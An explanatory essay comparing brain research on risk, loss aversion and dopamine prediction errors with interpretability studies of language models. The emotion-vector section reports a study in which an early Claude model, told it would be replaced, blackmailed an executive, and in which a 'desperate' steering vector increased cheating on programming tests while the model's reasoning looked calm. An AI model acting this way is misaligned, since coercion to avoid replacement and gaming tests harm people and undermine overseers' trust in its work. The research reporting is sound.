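It is also unclear whether accumbens activity reflects a taste for risk or a lack of restraint. In *Structural projections to the nucleus accumbens link to impulsive components*, Tisdall, MacNiven and colleagues (2024) studied the nerve pathways into the accumbens in 125 young adults. They used scans of how water moves through these pathways to estimate how coherent the fibres are. They then compared the estimates with scores for general risk preference and for impulsivity, derived from 39 measures of risk taking.

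More impulsive people had less coherent fibres between the midbrain's dopamine region and the accumbens, and more coherent fibres between the amygdala and the accumbens. The researchers had predicted both results. Because they thought the insula dampens the accumbens's reward signal, they had also predicted that the pathway from the right anterior insula would be related to general risk preference, but they found no robust relation.

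The predicted links held for impulsivity but not for general risk preference, although an exploratory analysis connected general risk preference with the pathway from the left medial prefrontal cortex. These results don't directly test the kind of choice that Kuhnen and Knutson studied, because Tisdall and colleagues left out the score for choices between lotteries, which wasn't stable enough when people retook the tests.

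### Emotion vectors in a language model

A language model has no accumbens or insula, but its internal activity may represent fear or excitement and affect what it does next. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) examines this in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, including "happy", "afraid", "brooding" and "proud", and had the model write short stories in which characters felt each emotion. They then recorded the model's activity as it processed the stories and extracted the pattern characteristic of each emotion, which they call an emotion vector.

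The researchers could then measure how strongly each vector was active at any point in a new text. *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, a commentary from the Luo Lab, a neuroscience laboratory at Stanford University, compares the vectors to rulers.

To test whether a vector made from stories about fear responds only to frightening words, the researchers varied just one number in a prompt. A user had taken some Tylenol, a brand of paracetamol, and wanted advice. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's reply, and the "calm" vector became less active. The vectors therefore respond to what the number implies. Here they track hazard rather than outcome variance. A larger dose makes harm both more likely and more severe, and the test didn't separate the two.

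Another experiment used 64 possible tasks, from being trusted "with something important to someone" to helping defraud elderly people. The researchers gave the model pairs of tasks and recorded which task in each pair it preferred. Vectors for pleasant emotions were more active for the tasks it preferred. Adding one of these vectors while the model read an option made it more likely to prefer that option.

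Steering also changed harmful behaviour. In one set of scenarios, the model acted as an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from the emails that another AI system would soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised this rate, and steering with the "calm" vector lowered it. The released version rarely blackmails.

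The researchers found the same pattern in programming tasks with requirements that no legitimate solution could meet. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failed attempt and peaked when the model considered a way to cheat the tests. Steering with this vector increased cheating, sometimes while the model's written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. Steering with the "calm" vector reduced cheating.

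These results don't fit a simple division into positive and negative arousal, because the vectors for intense negative emotions had different effects. In the anticipatory affect account, negative arousal promotes caution. The "nervous" vector fit this account, since weakening it made blackmail more common. Desperation is also unpleasant and agitated, but the "desperate" vector had the opposite effect. A moderate amount of anger increased blackmail, but at high strength the model revealed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage.

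### Anticipation or recognition?

The "afraid" vector might represent future harm, or it might only reflect that the text describes something frightening. The overdose test can't distinguish these, because a higher dose is both more alarming to read about and more dangerous for the user.

The blackmail scenario suggests that the same vector can be active both when the model reads about someone else's emotion and when it anticipates an event. The "desperate" vector first became active when the model read emails in which the executive begged a colleague to keep quiet about the affair. At that point it represented the executive's emotion. It became active again while the model wrote its own response, and peaked as the model reasoned that it had only seven minutes left and chose blackmail. This later activity looks more like anticipation, because it came before an action and concerned an approaching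 event.

One reason to expect the two to overlap is that a language model learns by predicting the next word in human writing. Recognising fear in a passage helps with this, because a frightened character will probably act differently from a calm one. But predicting how a story continues is different from expecting to benefit or be harmed oneself, as Knutson's volunteers did when they waited to win or lose real money.

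The experiment with pairs of tasks comes closest to the brain studies, because activity while the model read an option predicted its choice. It also went further than the scanning experiments, because steering directly changed the model's preferences, while none of those experiments controlled accumbens activity. But the tasks differed in how appealing they were, not in the probability or size of a payoff. The experiment therefore supports a link between emotion vectors and preference, but does not show whether the vectors affect the model's attitude to risk.

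Two prompts could separate anticipation from recognition. In one, the user took a large overdose an hour ago, and in the other, the user took the same overdose ten years ago and recovered completely. If "afraid" is equally active in both, it mainly responds to a frightening event. If it is much more active in the first, it depends on harm that may still happen. Researchers could then vary the stated chance of harm while keeping its severity fixed.

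### Arousal without a body

In people, anticipation also affects the body. Wu and colleagues describe research in which professional traders had stronger physical reactions, measured by signs such as heart rate and sweating, when markets were volatile. Theories differ on whether such changes help produce the choice.

According to the somatic marker hypothesis, a person facing a decision reactivates a bodily state learned in similar situations. Droutman and colleagues explain that this can happen in two ways. The body may re-enact the state, which the insula then registers, or the brain may activate the pattern in the insula without involving the body. If this hypothesis is right, a language model, which has no body, could have a counterpart only to the second. The anticipatory affect account requires only brain activity, so under that account the lack of a body doesn't by itself rule out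 something similar in a model.

The experiment on hunger provides a little evidence that a change in the body can leave risk taking much as it was. Skipping lunch raised the men's median hunger rating from 2 to 5 on a seven-point scale and clearly raised a form of ghrelin, a hormone linked to hunger. They chose the gamble 39% of the time when hungry and 45% when fed, and the analysis found moderate evidence of no difference. But hunger isn't the same as the tense arousal that comes before a gamble.

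A language model's lack of a body may matter more for how long an emotional state lasts. A person's racing heart can outlast the thought that caused it and continue into the next decision. Anthropic found that emotion vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming text rather than a lasting mood. While the model writes a story, the vectors follow the character's emotions, and they may return to the assistant's when the story ends.

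Researchers have fewer ways to check what a signal means in a model than in a person. Kim and colleagues could compare activity in the insula with the size of their volunteers' pupils. A model has no pupils or heartbeat, so the evidence that a vector represents fear comes from the text that activates it and the behaviour it changes. Anthropic says none of its findings show whether the model feels anything.

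Luo Lab considers it debatable whether a language model's emotional computations can teach us about those in biological brains. The lab sees more promise in using models to practice working out how a system's components work together, because researchers can inspect every component of a model and still not know this.

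## Possible losses and loss aversion

Loss aversion means giving a possible loss more weight in choice than a possible gain of the same size. Prospect theory builds it into its value function, v. Yang, Li and Stuphorn (2022), in *Primate anterior insular cortex represents economic decision variables proposed by prospect theory*, use a common version for a payoff x:

v(x) = x^α if x is a gain

v(x) = −λ · (−x)^α if x is a loss

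Whether a payoff is a gain or a loss depends on a reference point, usually what the person already has. When the exponent α is below 1, each extra dollar matters less than the one before. A person is loss averse when λ, the weight on losses, is above 1.

A bet with equal chances of winning 15 or losing 10 has an expected value of 0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × 10 = +2.5, so someone who cared only about expected value would accept it. For someone with λ = 2 and α = 1, the bet is worth 0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × 2 × 10 = −2.5, which is worse than the zero from refusing. This person would accept only if the possible win were more than 20.

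Loss aversion concerns possible future losses, unlike loss chasing, in which gamblers bet more in response to past losses.

### Other reasons to refuse the bet

Someone might refuse the same bet because they dislike variance. Adding 10 to every outcome separates this explanation from loss aversion. The choice is then between an even chance of 25 or nothing and a sure 10. The gamble's variance is still 156.25, and its expected value is still 2.5 higher than the sure amount. Someone who refused the original bet because of its variance should refuse this one too. Someone who refused only because they weighted losses twice as heavily as gains should accept, because the gamble no longer includes a loss.

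Probability weighting is less of a problem when the gain and the loss each have a probability of 0.5. If a person distorts the chances of gains and losses in the same way, the same weight multiplies both payoffs, so the distortion can't turn an attractive bet into an unattractive one.

A general reluctance to gamble is harder to rule out. Suppose someone weighs gains and losses equally but accepts a bet only if its expected value is above 5. This person also refuses to risk 10 for a possible win of 15, and also needs a win of more than 20. The difference from loss aversion appears only when the possible loss changes:

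| Possible loss | Win needed with a loss weight of 2 | Win needed with a fixed reluctance of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 40 | 30 |

Researchers therefore vary gains and losses separately. Some, including Yang and colleagues, also add a term for a fixed bias to the equation that predicts choices.

### A single value signal

Tom, Fox and colleagues (2007), in *The Neural Basis of Loss Aversion in Decision-Making Under Risk*, scanned 16 people while they considered 50/50 bets. The possible gain ranged from $10 to $40 and the possible loss from $5 to $20, with 16 amounts of each, which made 256 bets. Participants accepted or rejected each bet, either strongly or weakly. They had received $30 a week earlier and knew that three of their decisions would count for real money. They didn't learn any results during the scan, so the brain activity came from judging a bet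 rather than from waiting for its result.

To calculate λ, they divided the effect of an extra dollar of possible loss on a person's choices by the effect of an extra dollar of possible gain. The median λ was 1.93, with a range from 0.99 to 6.75.

Activity in the striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rose with the possible gain and fell with the possible loss. In the striatum, activity fell more per dollar of possible loss than it rose per dollar of possible gain in 14 of the 16 people. The same was true of 13 people in the prefrontal region. People with a larger difference in the ventral striatum also made more loss-averse choices. No region became more active as the possible loss grew. If loss aversion came from a separate system for fear or anxiety, regions such as the amygdala or anterior insula should have done so.

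These results are consistent with a single signal for the value of the bet, in which losses count more than gains. Tom and colleagues caution against reading too much into a failure to find activity with fMRI. But when they compared the worst bets with the best ones, they found no active voxels in the amygdala and only two isolated ones in the insula, even at a very lenient threshold.

The design doesn't rule out two other explanations for the steeper response to losses, one of which is an aversion to variance. The variance of an even bet with gain G and loss L is ((G + L)/2)², so raising either amount increases it. For someone who dislikes variance, this makes a larger gain less attractive than it would otherwise be and a larger loss even worse. The slope would then be steeper for losses even if λ were 1.

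The payoff ranges may also matter. Gains varied by $30 and losses by $15, because the researchers expected people to be about twice as sensitive to losses. If the brain scales its responses to the range of amounts offered, this difference in ranges alone would make a dollar of loss count twice as much as a dollar of gain. *Efficient value synthesis in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2024) reports that loss aversion adapts to the ranges of gains and losses.

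### Damage to the amygdala

Lesion evidence suggests that the amygdala contributes to loss aversion. *Amygdala damage eliminates monetary loss aversion* (De Martino et al., 2010) studied two people with amygdala damage on both sides of the brain. Both were far less loss averse than matched controls, although they responded normally to changes in a gamble's expected value and risk. According to Caltech, where some of the researchers worked, one gamble offered an even chance of winning $20 or losing $15. Most people reject this bet, as anyone with λ above 1.33 should.

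This is half of a double dissociation, which would also require a patient who remains loss averse but no longer responds to expected value. The sample of two patients is also very small, though such damage is rare.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict, since the amygdala may help determine how much a loss counts while the striatum and prefrontal cortex represent the resulting value. De Martino and colleagues suggest that the amygdala works by inhibiting actions that could turn out badly. *The Functional and Structural Neural Basis of Individual Differences in Loss Aversion* (Canessa, Motterlini and colleagues, 2013) cites further evidence that the amygdala is involved: strategies for regulating emotion reduce both loss aversion and the amygdala's response to losses.

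Later brain-imaging studies also found amygdala activity related to loss aversion, but that activity didn't always rise with the size of the possible loss. In *Emotion-induced loss aversion and striatal-amygdala coupling in low-anxious individuals*, activity in both the right amygdala and the ventral striatum rose as gains grew and losses shrank. *The Effect of Wealth Shocks on Loss Aversion* found a loss-aversion network that included both regions. Fear may not explain loss aversion. *Neural mediation of greed personality trait on economic risk-taking* notes that people with untreated anxiety were about as loss averse as healthy people.

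The evidence on the insula is also mixed. In *Expected value and sensitivity to punishment modulate insular cortex activity*, Von Siebenthal, Boucher and colleagues (2020) describe Canessa's finding that the posterior insula tracks the size of possible losses. In their own experiment, 31 people chose between two wheels of fortune, with gains and losses on separate trials. Activity in the right posterior insula rose with the expected value of the chosen wheel but didn't differ significantly between gains and losses. Both findings concern the back of the insula, while the anticipatory activity described earlier was at the front.

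Amygdala damage doesn't remove every effect of presenting an outcome as a loss. *Framing effect following bilateral amygdala lesion* (Talmi, Hurlemann and colleagues, 2010) describes tests of two patients with a rare disease that destroys the amygdala. The patients gambled more than healthy people but still showed the framing effect, choosing differently depending on whether the researchers described the same outcome as a gain or a loss.

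In prospect theory, this effect comes mainly from the curvature α. If α is 0.88, a sure gain of 50 is worth 50^0.88, or 31.3, while an even chance of gaining 100 is worth only 28.8. For losses of the same sizes, the values are −31.3λ and −28.8λ. The gamble is then the better option whatever λ is, so a framing effect is not evidence of loss aversion.

### Seventy analyses of the same scans

Brain studies can also disagree because researchers analyse their data differently. To see how much this matters, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the same scans of people considering 50/50 bets, and published the results in 2020. The dataset, described in *fMRI data of mixed gambles*, covers 108 volunteers. Half of them saw gains over the same range as the losses, while for the other half the largest gain was twice the largest loss. According to *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis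 in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, each team answered yes or no to nine hypotheses, each linking activity in a particular brain region to a particular feature of the task.

The teams disagreed substantially on most of the hypotheses. To answer yes or no, each team had to apply a statistical threshold to its map of effects across the brain. *Go Figure* argues that readers have paid too little attention to the study's finding that, before thresholding, the maps from a large group of teams were strongly correlated with one another. If one team calculated a score of 3.0 for the amygdala and another calculated 3.2, a threshold of 3.1 would give them opposite answers from nearly the same result.

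A single published brain map is therefore a poor standard for judging a language model. Whether a model's response to losses looked "brain-like" could depend on which team made the map. Researchers would do better to compare the model with effects that recur across analyses and samples, including effects that fall below the statistical threshold. Even then, agreement between teams can't correct a flaw in the experiment, because the teams all used the same data.

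### Insula neurons in two monkeys

A voxel pools too many cells to show whether some respond only to losses. Yang and colleagues recorded 240 single neurons in the anterior insula of two macaques that gambled for tokens. A monkey received water once it had collected six tokens. On each choice trial, it chose between a gamble and a sure option. Each trial involved either only gains or only losses, in both cases of up to three tokens.

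To find out what each neuron encoded, the researchers used trials with a single option and measured activity before the monkey's eyes moved to it. Of the 240 neurons, 149 encoded at least one of these variables:

| Variable | Number of neurons |
|---|---|
| Tokens owned at the start of the trial | 105 |
| Value of the option as a gain or loss | 73 |
| Risk (outcome variance, or whether the option was safe or uncertain) | 19 |
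| Expected number of tokens at the end | 9 |

The numbers add up to more than 149 because 50 neurons encoded more than one variable, an example of mixed selectivity. Far more neurons encoded gains and losses relative to the current number of tokens than encoded the expected final total, which fits prospect theory's idea of a reference point.

Of the 73 value neurons, 29 followed value only for losses, 4 only for gains, and 14 across both. Another 13 distinguished gains from losses regardless of the amount, and the remaining 13 responded to the size of the gain or loss.

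The neurons that responded only to losses are good evidence that losses are coded separately, but weaker evidence that this coding produces loss aversion. Neurons that tracked losses responded more steeply than those that tracked gains, but the difference was just short of significance (p = 0.054). Only one of the two monkeys was loss averse. Its average λ was between 2.4 and 3.9, depending on how many tokens it had, while the other monkey's stayed close to 1. Yet both monkeys had a similar mix of neuron types, so an animal can code losses separately without giving them extra weight. A single value signal of the kind Tom and colleagues described can also give losses extra weight without a separate code.

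To study risk attitude, the researchers selected trials on which a monkey chose the option with the lower expected value. They classed a trial as risk seeking if that option was the gamble and as risk avoiding if it was the sure one. The activity of 20 neurons distinguished these two kinds of trial. Across all choice trials, the activity of 19 neurons, including 4 of those 20, predicted whether the monkey would gamble.

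The link is weak, and the evidence for it is only correlational. If the tests used the usual 5% threshold, about 12 neurons would pass each test by chance. Whether a neuron predicted choice or risk attitude also did not depend significantly on what it encoded.

### Loss aversion and framing in language models

Most evidence about how language models treat losses comes from their answers, which show little loss aversion. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) gave nine models choices between 50/50 gambles and sure amounts, with gains and losses of £0.20 to £12. Estimates of the loss-aversion coefficient λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59. When the gamble and the sure amount had the same expected value, most models preferred the sure amount. With λ so close to 1, a dislike of variance or a bias against gambling may explain this preference better than loss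 aversion.

The models also rated how each outcome would feel, from −50 to +50. When they rated one outcome at a time, eight of the nine gave gains more extreme ratings than equal losses, the reverse of loss aversion. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, rated gains of £6 to £12 at the top of the scale, but losses of the same size about halfway to the bottom. When the models rated all the outcomes in a single prompt, this difference disappeared in one model and slightly reversed in another, so the ratings don't reveal a fixed value function inside the model.

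How much models differ from people in loss aversion (λ) depends on which estimate for people is right. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) cites three analyses of past experiments, which found average λ values of 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. The 1.07 estimate comes from a reanalysis of the data behind the 1.96 estimate, using only lotteries that had equal-sized gains and losses and that the experimenters hadn't presented in order.

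Yechiam and Tarabeih also showed that a prompt can make a model loss averse. They gave GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B scientific papers on loss aversion and then offered them a series of even bets. The more loss aversion a paper reported in people, the more the models showed, even though the papers described loss aversion as a bias. But the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, so their answers may have been predictions of what people would do.

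Framing effects in models depend on the story around the numbers. In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) gave five models scenarios in which every option had the same expected value. In a championship match, the models chose the riskiest tactic 86% of the time when their team was losing, and the safest tactic 89% of the time when the score was level. A story about changing careers had the opposite effect. The models chose the safe option 87% of the time in the loss version, but only 42% of the time in the gain version. When Payne gave two of the models similar choices in purely mathematical form, the framing effect disappeared.

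These results concern framing, so they don't measure λ. The championship story also changes more than the description, because a team 15 points behind with two minutes left has good reason to take risks.

Training for mathematical reasoning seems to make models less sensitive to whether payoffs are gains or losses. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with 360 people on the same gambles. Reasoning models mostly chose the option with the higher expected value for both gains and losses. Conversational models were more sensitive than people to the difference between gains and losses.

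Ge and colleagues avoided using λ in their main analysis because choices between pure losses can't reveal it. In such choices, the probability of choosing option A over option B is:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · λ · d))

Here β is how consistently the model picks the better option, and d is A's advantage before applying the loss weight λ. Doubling λ has the same effect as doubling β, so a model that looks highly loss averse may only be more consistent. Mixed bets avoid this problem because λ applies to the loss but not to the gain.

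Describing payoffs as losses can have the opposite of the effect that a naive account of loss aversion predicts, as Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) note in *Engineering Simplicity*. They had four older models bid in auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid what the prize is worth to the bidder, but the models bid $2.67 too little on average. When the prompt gave them a starting sum and described outcomes as losses from it, they bid $3.44 too little. That prompt also told the models to think carefully about what they might lose, which may have made them more cautious in general.

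### Do language models code losses separately?

No study appears to have shown that a language model codes losses separately from gains of the same size. The closest work is *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which offered models a grid of 50/50 bets similar to Tom's and compared which ones they accepted with and without steering towards fear. Without steering, the Qwen3 models that reason before answering had a λ of about 1. Fear could make a model less willing to accept any gamble, so a change under steering would not show that the model codes losses separately.

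A probe that distinguishes "win $10" from "lose $10" would also be weak evidence, because it could simply detect the different words. A better test would vary the amounts in mixed bets and measure the residual stream just before the model answers. Let g be the average change in the residual stream for each extra dollar of possible gain, and k the change for each extra dollar of possible loss. If the model carries only a single value signal like the one Tom and colleagues described, then:

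k = −λ · g

Gains and losses would move the activity in opposite directions along the same line. If k pointed in another direction, the model would carry information about losses beyond their effect on the bet's overall value. Researchers could then steer the model along the part of k perpendicular to g. If the model uses that part as a loss signal, steering should change which mixed bets it accepts but not its choices between pure gains.

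## Reward prediction errors in dopamine neurons and language models

Reward prediction errors occur both when a reward arrives and when earlier news changes what there is to expect. The temporal-difference error, or TD error, covers both cases:

δ = r + γ · V(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward in the current step, V(now) is the total future reward expected before the step, and V(next) is the total expected after it. The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A positive δ means the step went better than expected, and a negative δ means it went worse.

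Suppose a light comes on, a tone follows, and a monkey then receives a drop of juice worth 1. The monkey can't predict when the light will come on, so the expected reward before it stays at zero. With γ = 1, and a learning rule that adds half of each error to the value of the event before it, the errors are:

| | Light | Tone | Juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Trial 2 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
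| Trial 3 | +0.25 | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| After long training | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| After long training, no juice | +1 | 0 | −1 |

The juice in trial 1 produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, which raises the tone's value from 0 to 0.5. In trial 2, the tone produces an error of 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, and the juice's error falls to 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. These errors raise the light's value to 0.25 and the tone's to 0.75. After enough trials, the whole error occurs at the light, because it is the only event the monkey can't predict. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error when it was due is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

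### Recordings from dopamine neurons

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain send branches to the frontal cortex and the striatum, including the nucleus accumbens. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) showed that these neurons fire in monkeys in a pattern resembling the one in the table. Before training, most of the neurons fired a short burst when the monkey received juice. After several days in which a light came before the juice, they fired at the light instead of the juice. When a monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing fell below its normal rate at the moment the juice would have arrived. Nothing in the room marked that moment, which came more than a second after the light, so the drop must have depended on an internal expectation of when the juice was due.

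Apple and juice produced similar bursts, while air puffs and drops of salty water produced none. The signal therefore amounts to a single signed number for how much better or worse the outcome was than expected.

In the theory, this number controls learning. The strength w of a connection changes by:

Δw = α · x · δ

Here x is the activity of the input and α is the learning rate. Every connection receives the same δ, and x determines which connections change. The rule explains an effect psychologists call blocking. Once a rat has learned that a light predicts food, it learns nothing about a sound added to the light, because the food no longer produces a prediction error.

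Stimulation experiments support a causal role for dopamine neurons in learning. In *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations*, mice turned a wheel left or right to earn a one-second burst of stimulation to their dopamine neurons, with no food or drink as a reward. One direction produced stimulation 70% of the time and the other 10%, and these probabilities swapped without warning. The mice adjusted their choices by trial and error. *Updating dopamine reward signals* (Schultz, 2013) describes the dopamine signal as essential for changing the strength of synapses, the connections between neurons.

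Dopamine neurons don't broadcast a perfectly uniform signal. *Distinct temporal difference error signals in dopamine axons in three regions* found that signals across the striatum resembled temporal difference (TD) errors but were biased towards positive or negative errors depending on the region.

### A ramp that looks like uncertainty

Fiorillo, Tobler and Schultz (2003), in *Discrete Coding of Reward Probability and Uncertainty by Dopamine Neurons*, found a second, slower signal. Monkeys saw one of five pictures for two seconds, each signalling a different probability of juice (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1). The neurons' initial burst when the picture appeared grew with the probability, as the TD error should. Firing then rose gradually until the juice was due, most steeply when the probability was 0.5. The researchers concluded that this gradual rise represents uncertainty.

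The ramp is a problem for TD theory. The picture reliably predicts the ramp, so under the theory the response should move back to the picture, just as the error moved from the juice to the light.

Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005), in *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*, proposed that the ramp comes from averaging over trials. Dopamine neurons fire only two to four times a second at rest, which leaves little room for a decrease. Positive errors raised firing by about 270%, while negative errors lowered it by only about 55%. If juice worth 1 arrives with probability p, the error is 1 − p when it comes and −p when it doesn't. Suppose negative errors appear in the recording at only a fraction d of their true size. The average recorded error is then:

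p · (1 − p) − (1 − p) · d · p = (1 − d) · p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) is the variance of the reward, so averaging can make an ordinary error signal look like a variance signal, even if no neuron represents variance. In the version of TD learning that Niv and colleagues used, errors also travel back from the juice to the picture over successive trials, and averaging them produces a ramp.

Fiorillo, Tobler and Schultz (2005) replied with further analyses in *Evidence that the delay-period activity of dopamine neurons corresponds to reward uncertainty*. If the ramp consisted of errors left over from earlier trials, it should have been higher after a rewarded trial than after an unrewarded one. It did not differ significantly in 51 of 54 neurons, and chance alone would produce about three exceptions. When pictures predicted two equally likely amounts of juice, the ramp grew with the gap between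 the amounts, but the burst at the reward stayed the same. Leftover errors of equal size shouldn't produce ramps of different heights.

These results are strong evidence against Niv and colleagues' explanation, but they don't prove that the ramp represents uncertainty. *Tamping Ramping* (Lloyd and Dayan, 2015) considers other causes for similar ramps in dopamine levels in the striatum, including uncertainty about when the animal will act and a direct effect of dopamine on choice.

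The constant burst also shows that dopamine neurons don't follow the raw formula for δ. Tobler, Fiorillo and Schultz found in *Adaptive Coding of Reward Value by Dopamine Neurons* that the neurons adjust their sensitivity according to the variance of the possible rewards. When the possible rewards span a narrow range, a reward slightly above average can produce as large a burst as one far above average does in a wide range.

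### Spread without a risk cell

In the learning rule above, the value of a cue settles at the average reward, so it doesn't reflect the spread of rewards. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues proposed in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (2020) that dopamine neurons differ in how strongly they respond to positive and negative errors, and that each one learns from its own prediction.

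Suppose a neuron multiplies positive errors by a and negative errors by b. For a gamble that pays 0 or 10 at even odds, its prediction V stops changing when the two balance:

0.5 · a · (10 − V) = 0.5 · b · V, so V = 10 · a / (a + b)

The same calculation for three options with an expected value of 5 gives these predictions:

| Weight on positive : negative errors | Sure 5 | 4 or 6 | 0 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
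| 1 : 3 ("pessimistic") | 5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 : 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 : 1 ("optimistic") | 5 | 5.5 | 7.5 |

The gap between the top and bottom rows grows with the spread of the outcomes, but no single row represents risk. A researcher looking for one neuron that fires more for riskier gambles could miss this code.

Dabney and colleagues tested the theory on recordings of single neurons in mice. Each neuron has a reversal point, the reward size at which its response changes from a decrease to an increase. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* summarises the results. Neurons differed in their reversal points and in how they weighted positive errors relative to negative ones, and the two were correlated. The researchers could also decode the distribution of rewards from the population. The correlation is the most informative result, because the theory predicts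 it and random differences between neurons would not produce it.

Later studies extend the idea, but their results are harder to interpret. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* looked for the same kind of code in the cortex, where many neurons fire more for every reward, even the smallest. It therefore measured reversal points against each neuron's average response instead of its resting rate, so its results aren't directly comparable with those from dopamine neurons. In the study of three striatal regions, dopamine signals in one region had low reversal points, like those of "pessimistic" neurons, but the researchers say more specific tests would be needed to link this to a distributional code.

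### A prediction-error feature in Llama

The first prominent search for a TD error in a large language model used a task with stated rewards. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) gave Meta's Llama 3 70B a two-step task in text. The model first chose left or right to reach an apple or an orange, which earned no points, and then chose left or right again to earn points. It played 30 rounds in each of 100 runs, with random choices in the first seven rounds. Its weights never changed, so it could improve only by using earlier rounds in its prompt.

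Llama 3 70B often found the best choices, while the 8B version performed at about chance. Q-learning, an algorithm that stores a value for each action and corrects it with the TD error, fitted the larger model's choices better than a version that used only immediate rewards.

The researchers then trained a separate SAE on each of the model's 80 blocks, using activity from three variants of the task. A feature in block 34 had the highest correlation with the TD error of the fitted Q-learning model (r = 0.58). It also jumped when the rewards or routes changed unexpectedly. Setting this feature to zero reduced the model's score and made its choices less like Q-learning. Removing the block's least correlated feature did not make the choices less like Q-learning. Clamping the TD feature at −10 also weakened later features' correlations with values and TD errors.

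A correlation of 0.58 accounts for about a third of the variation. The feature was the best match from all 80 SAEs, and the researchers averaged the TD error over the last four steps because that fitted the model well. A feature that followed only recent points would also correlate with the TD error. The control is also fairly weak, because a feature unrelated to the TD error may have little to do with the task.

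Two other experiments add evidence that TD errors matter in this model. In one, Llama predicted the moves of Q-learning agents on a five-by-five grid. Four features that each correlated with the TD error at 0.75 or higher were important for its accuracy, while control features from the same blocks had little effect.

In the other experiment, which had no rewards, Llama read words generated by a random walk on a hidden network and predicted the next word. A TD error for learning which words tend to follow one another matched the model's features much better than simple surprise did (maximum r = 0.60 against 0.18). Removing the best-matching feature lowered accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%; the highest expected accuracy for any predictor was 25%. TD learning is a general method of prediction, so a TD-like feature isn't necessarily about reward.

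### Value neurons

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, use more of the biological vocabulary, describing "value neurons" and "dopamine neurons" inside models that solve maths problems. A "neuron" is one coordinate (a single number) of the residual stream, not an MLP neuron. "Value" is the probability that the model will finish with a correct answer if it continues from its current point.

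To find value neurons, the researchers trained a small two-layer network as a probe. It took the residual stream at one layer as input and predicted the final result, which was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They trained it with TD errors, so its estimates also had to be consistent from one token to the next.

They then ran a pruning test. For each coordinate, they added up the absolute values of the weights that connect it to the probe. They removed the coordinates with the smallest totals and tested the probe on new problems. Its accuracy barely fell even after they removed 99% of the coordinates. They call the remaining coordinates value neurons.

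The test shows that a few coordinates are enough for the probe, but the other 99% may carry the same information. A large weight also doesn't prove that a coordinate represents value, because the coordinate may only cancel noise, as in Haufe and colleagues' two-channel example.

Before the model starts writing, the prediction is only modestly accurate. In 67% of comparisons, averaged over four models and two sets of questions, the value neurons ranked a problem the model would solve above one it would fail. Question length alone gave 62%, and for one model it was more accurate than the value neurons on both sets. The probe may therefore be partly detecting signs of difficulty. At the end of the response, the value neurons' accuracy was mostly above 80%.

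### Removing 1% of the coordinates

The most striking result comes from setting the top 1% of value neurons to zero. In a version of Qwen-2.5-7B trained by reinforcement learning, that is about 36 of 3,584 coordinates. The model normally solved 75.2% of a set of 500 maths problems. After the researchers changed a single layer, it solved:

| Layer | Value neurons removed | Random 1% removed | 1% chosen by Wanda removed |
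|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 73.4% |

Wanda is a method for finding the important parts of a network from the sizes of its weights and activations. The researchers also trained a probe to predict the next token instead of success, and removing the 1% of coordinates with the largest weights in that probe did no harm. So high probe weights alone don't make a coordinate essential.

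To test whether the effect was specific to reasoning, the researchers removed the value neurons of layer 2 and tried other tasks. Accuracy fell from 93.0% to 52.8% on school maths problems and from 82.2% to 66.2% on science questions. It changed much less on two tests of factual recall, rising from 42.6% to 46.2% on one and falling from 27.2% to 24.2% on the other.

This result fits a role in reasoning better than a role in estimating success. A model that lost only its estimate of success might abandon good approaches or stick with bad ones, but it should still solve easy problems. A fall to 1.2% suggests much broader damage. The test of factual recall used layer 2, where the damage to maths was smallest.

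Answer length could explain part of the difference. Suppose the damage gives each token a 0.3% chance of making the answer wrong. A 300-token solution would then be correct about 41% of the time (0.997^300), and a ten-token fact about 97% of the time. Long writing tasks that need little reasoning would help separate the effect of length from the effect of reasoning.

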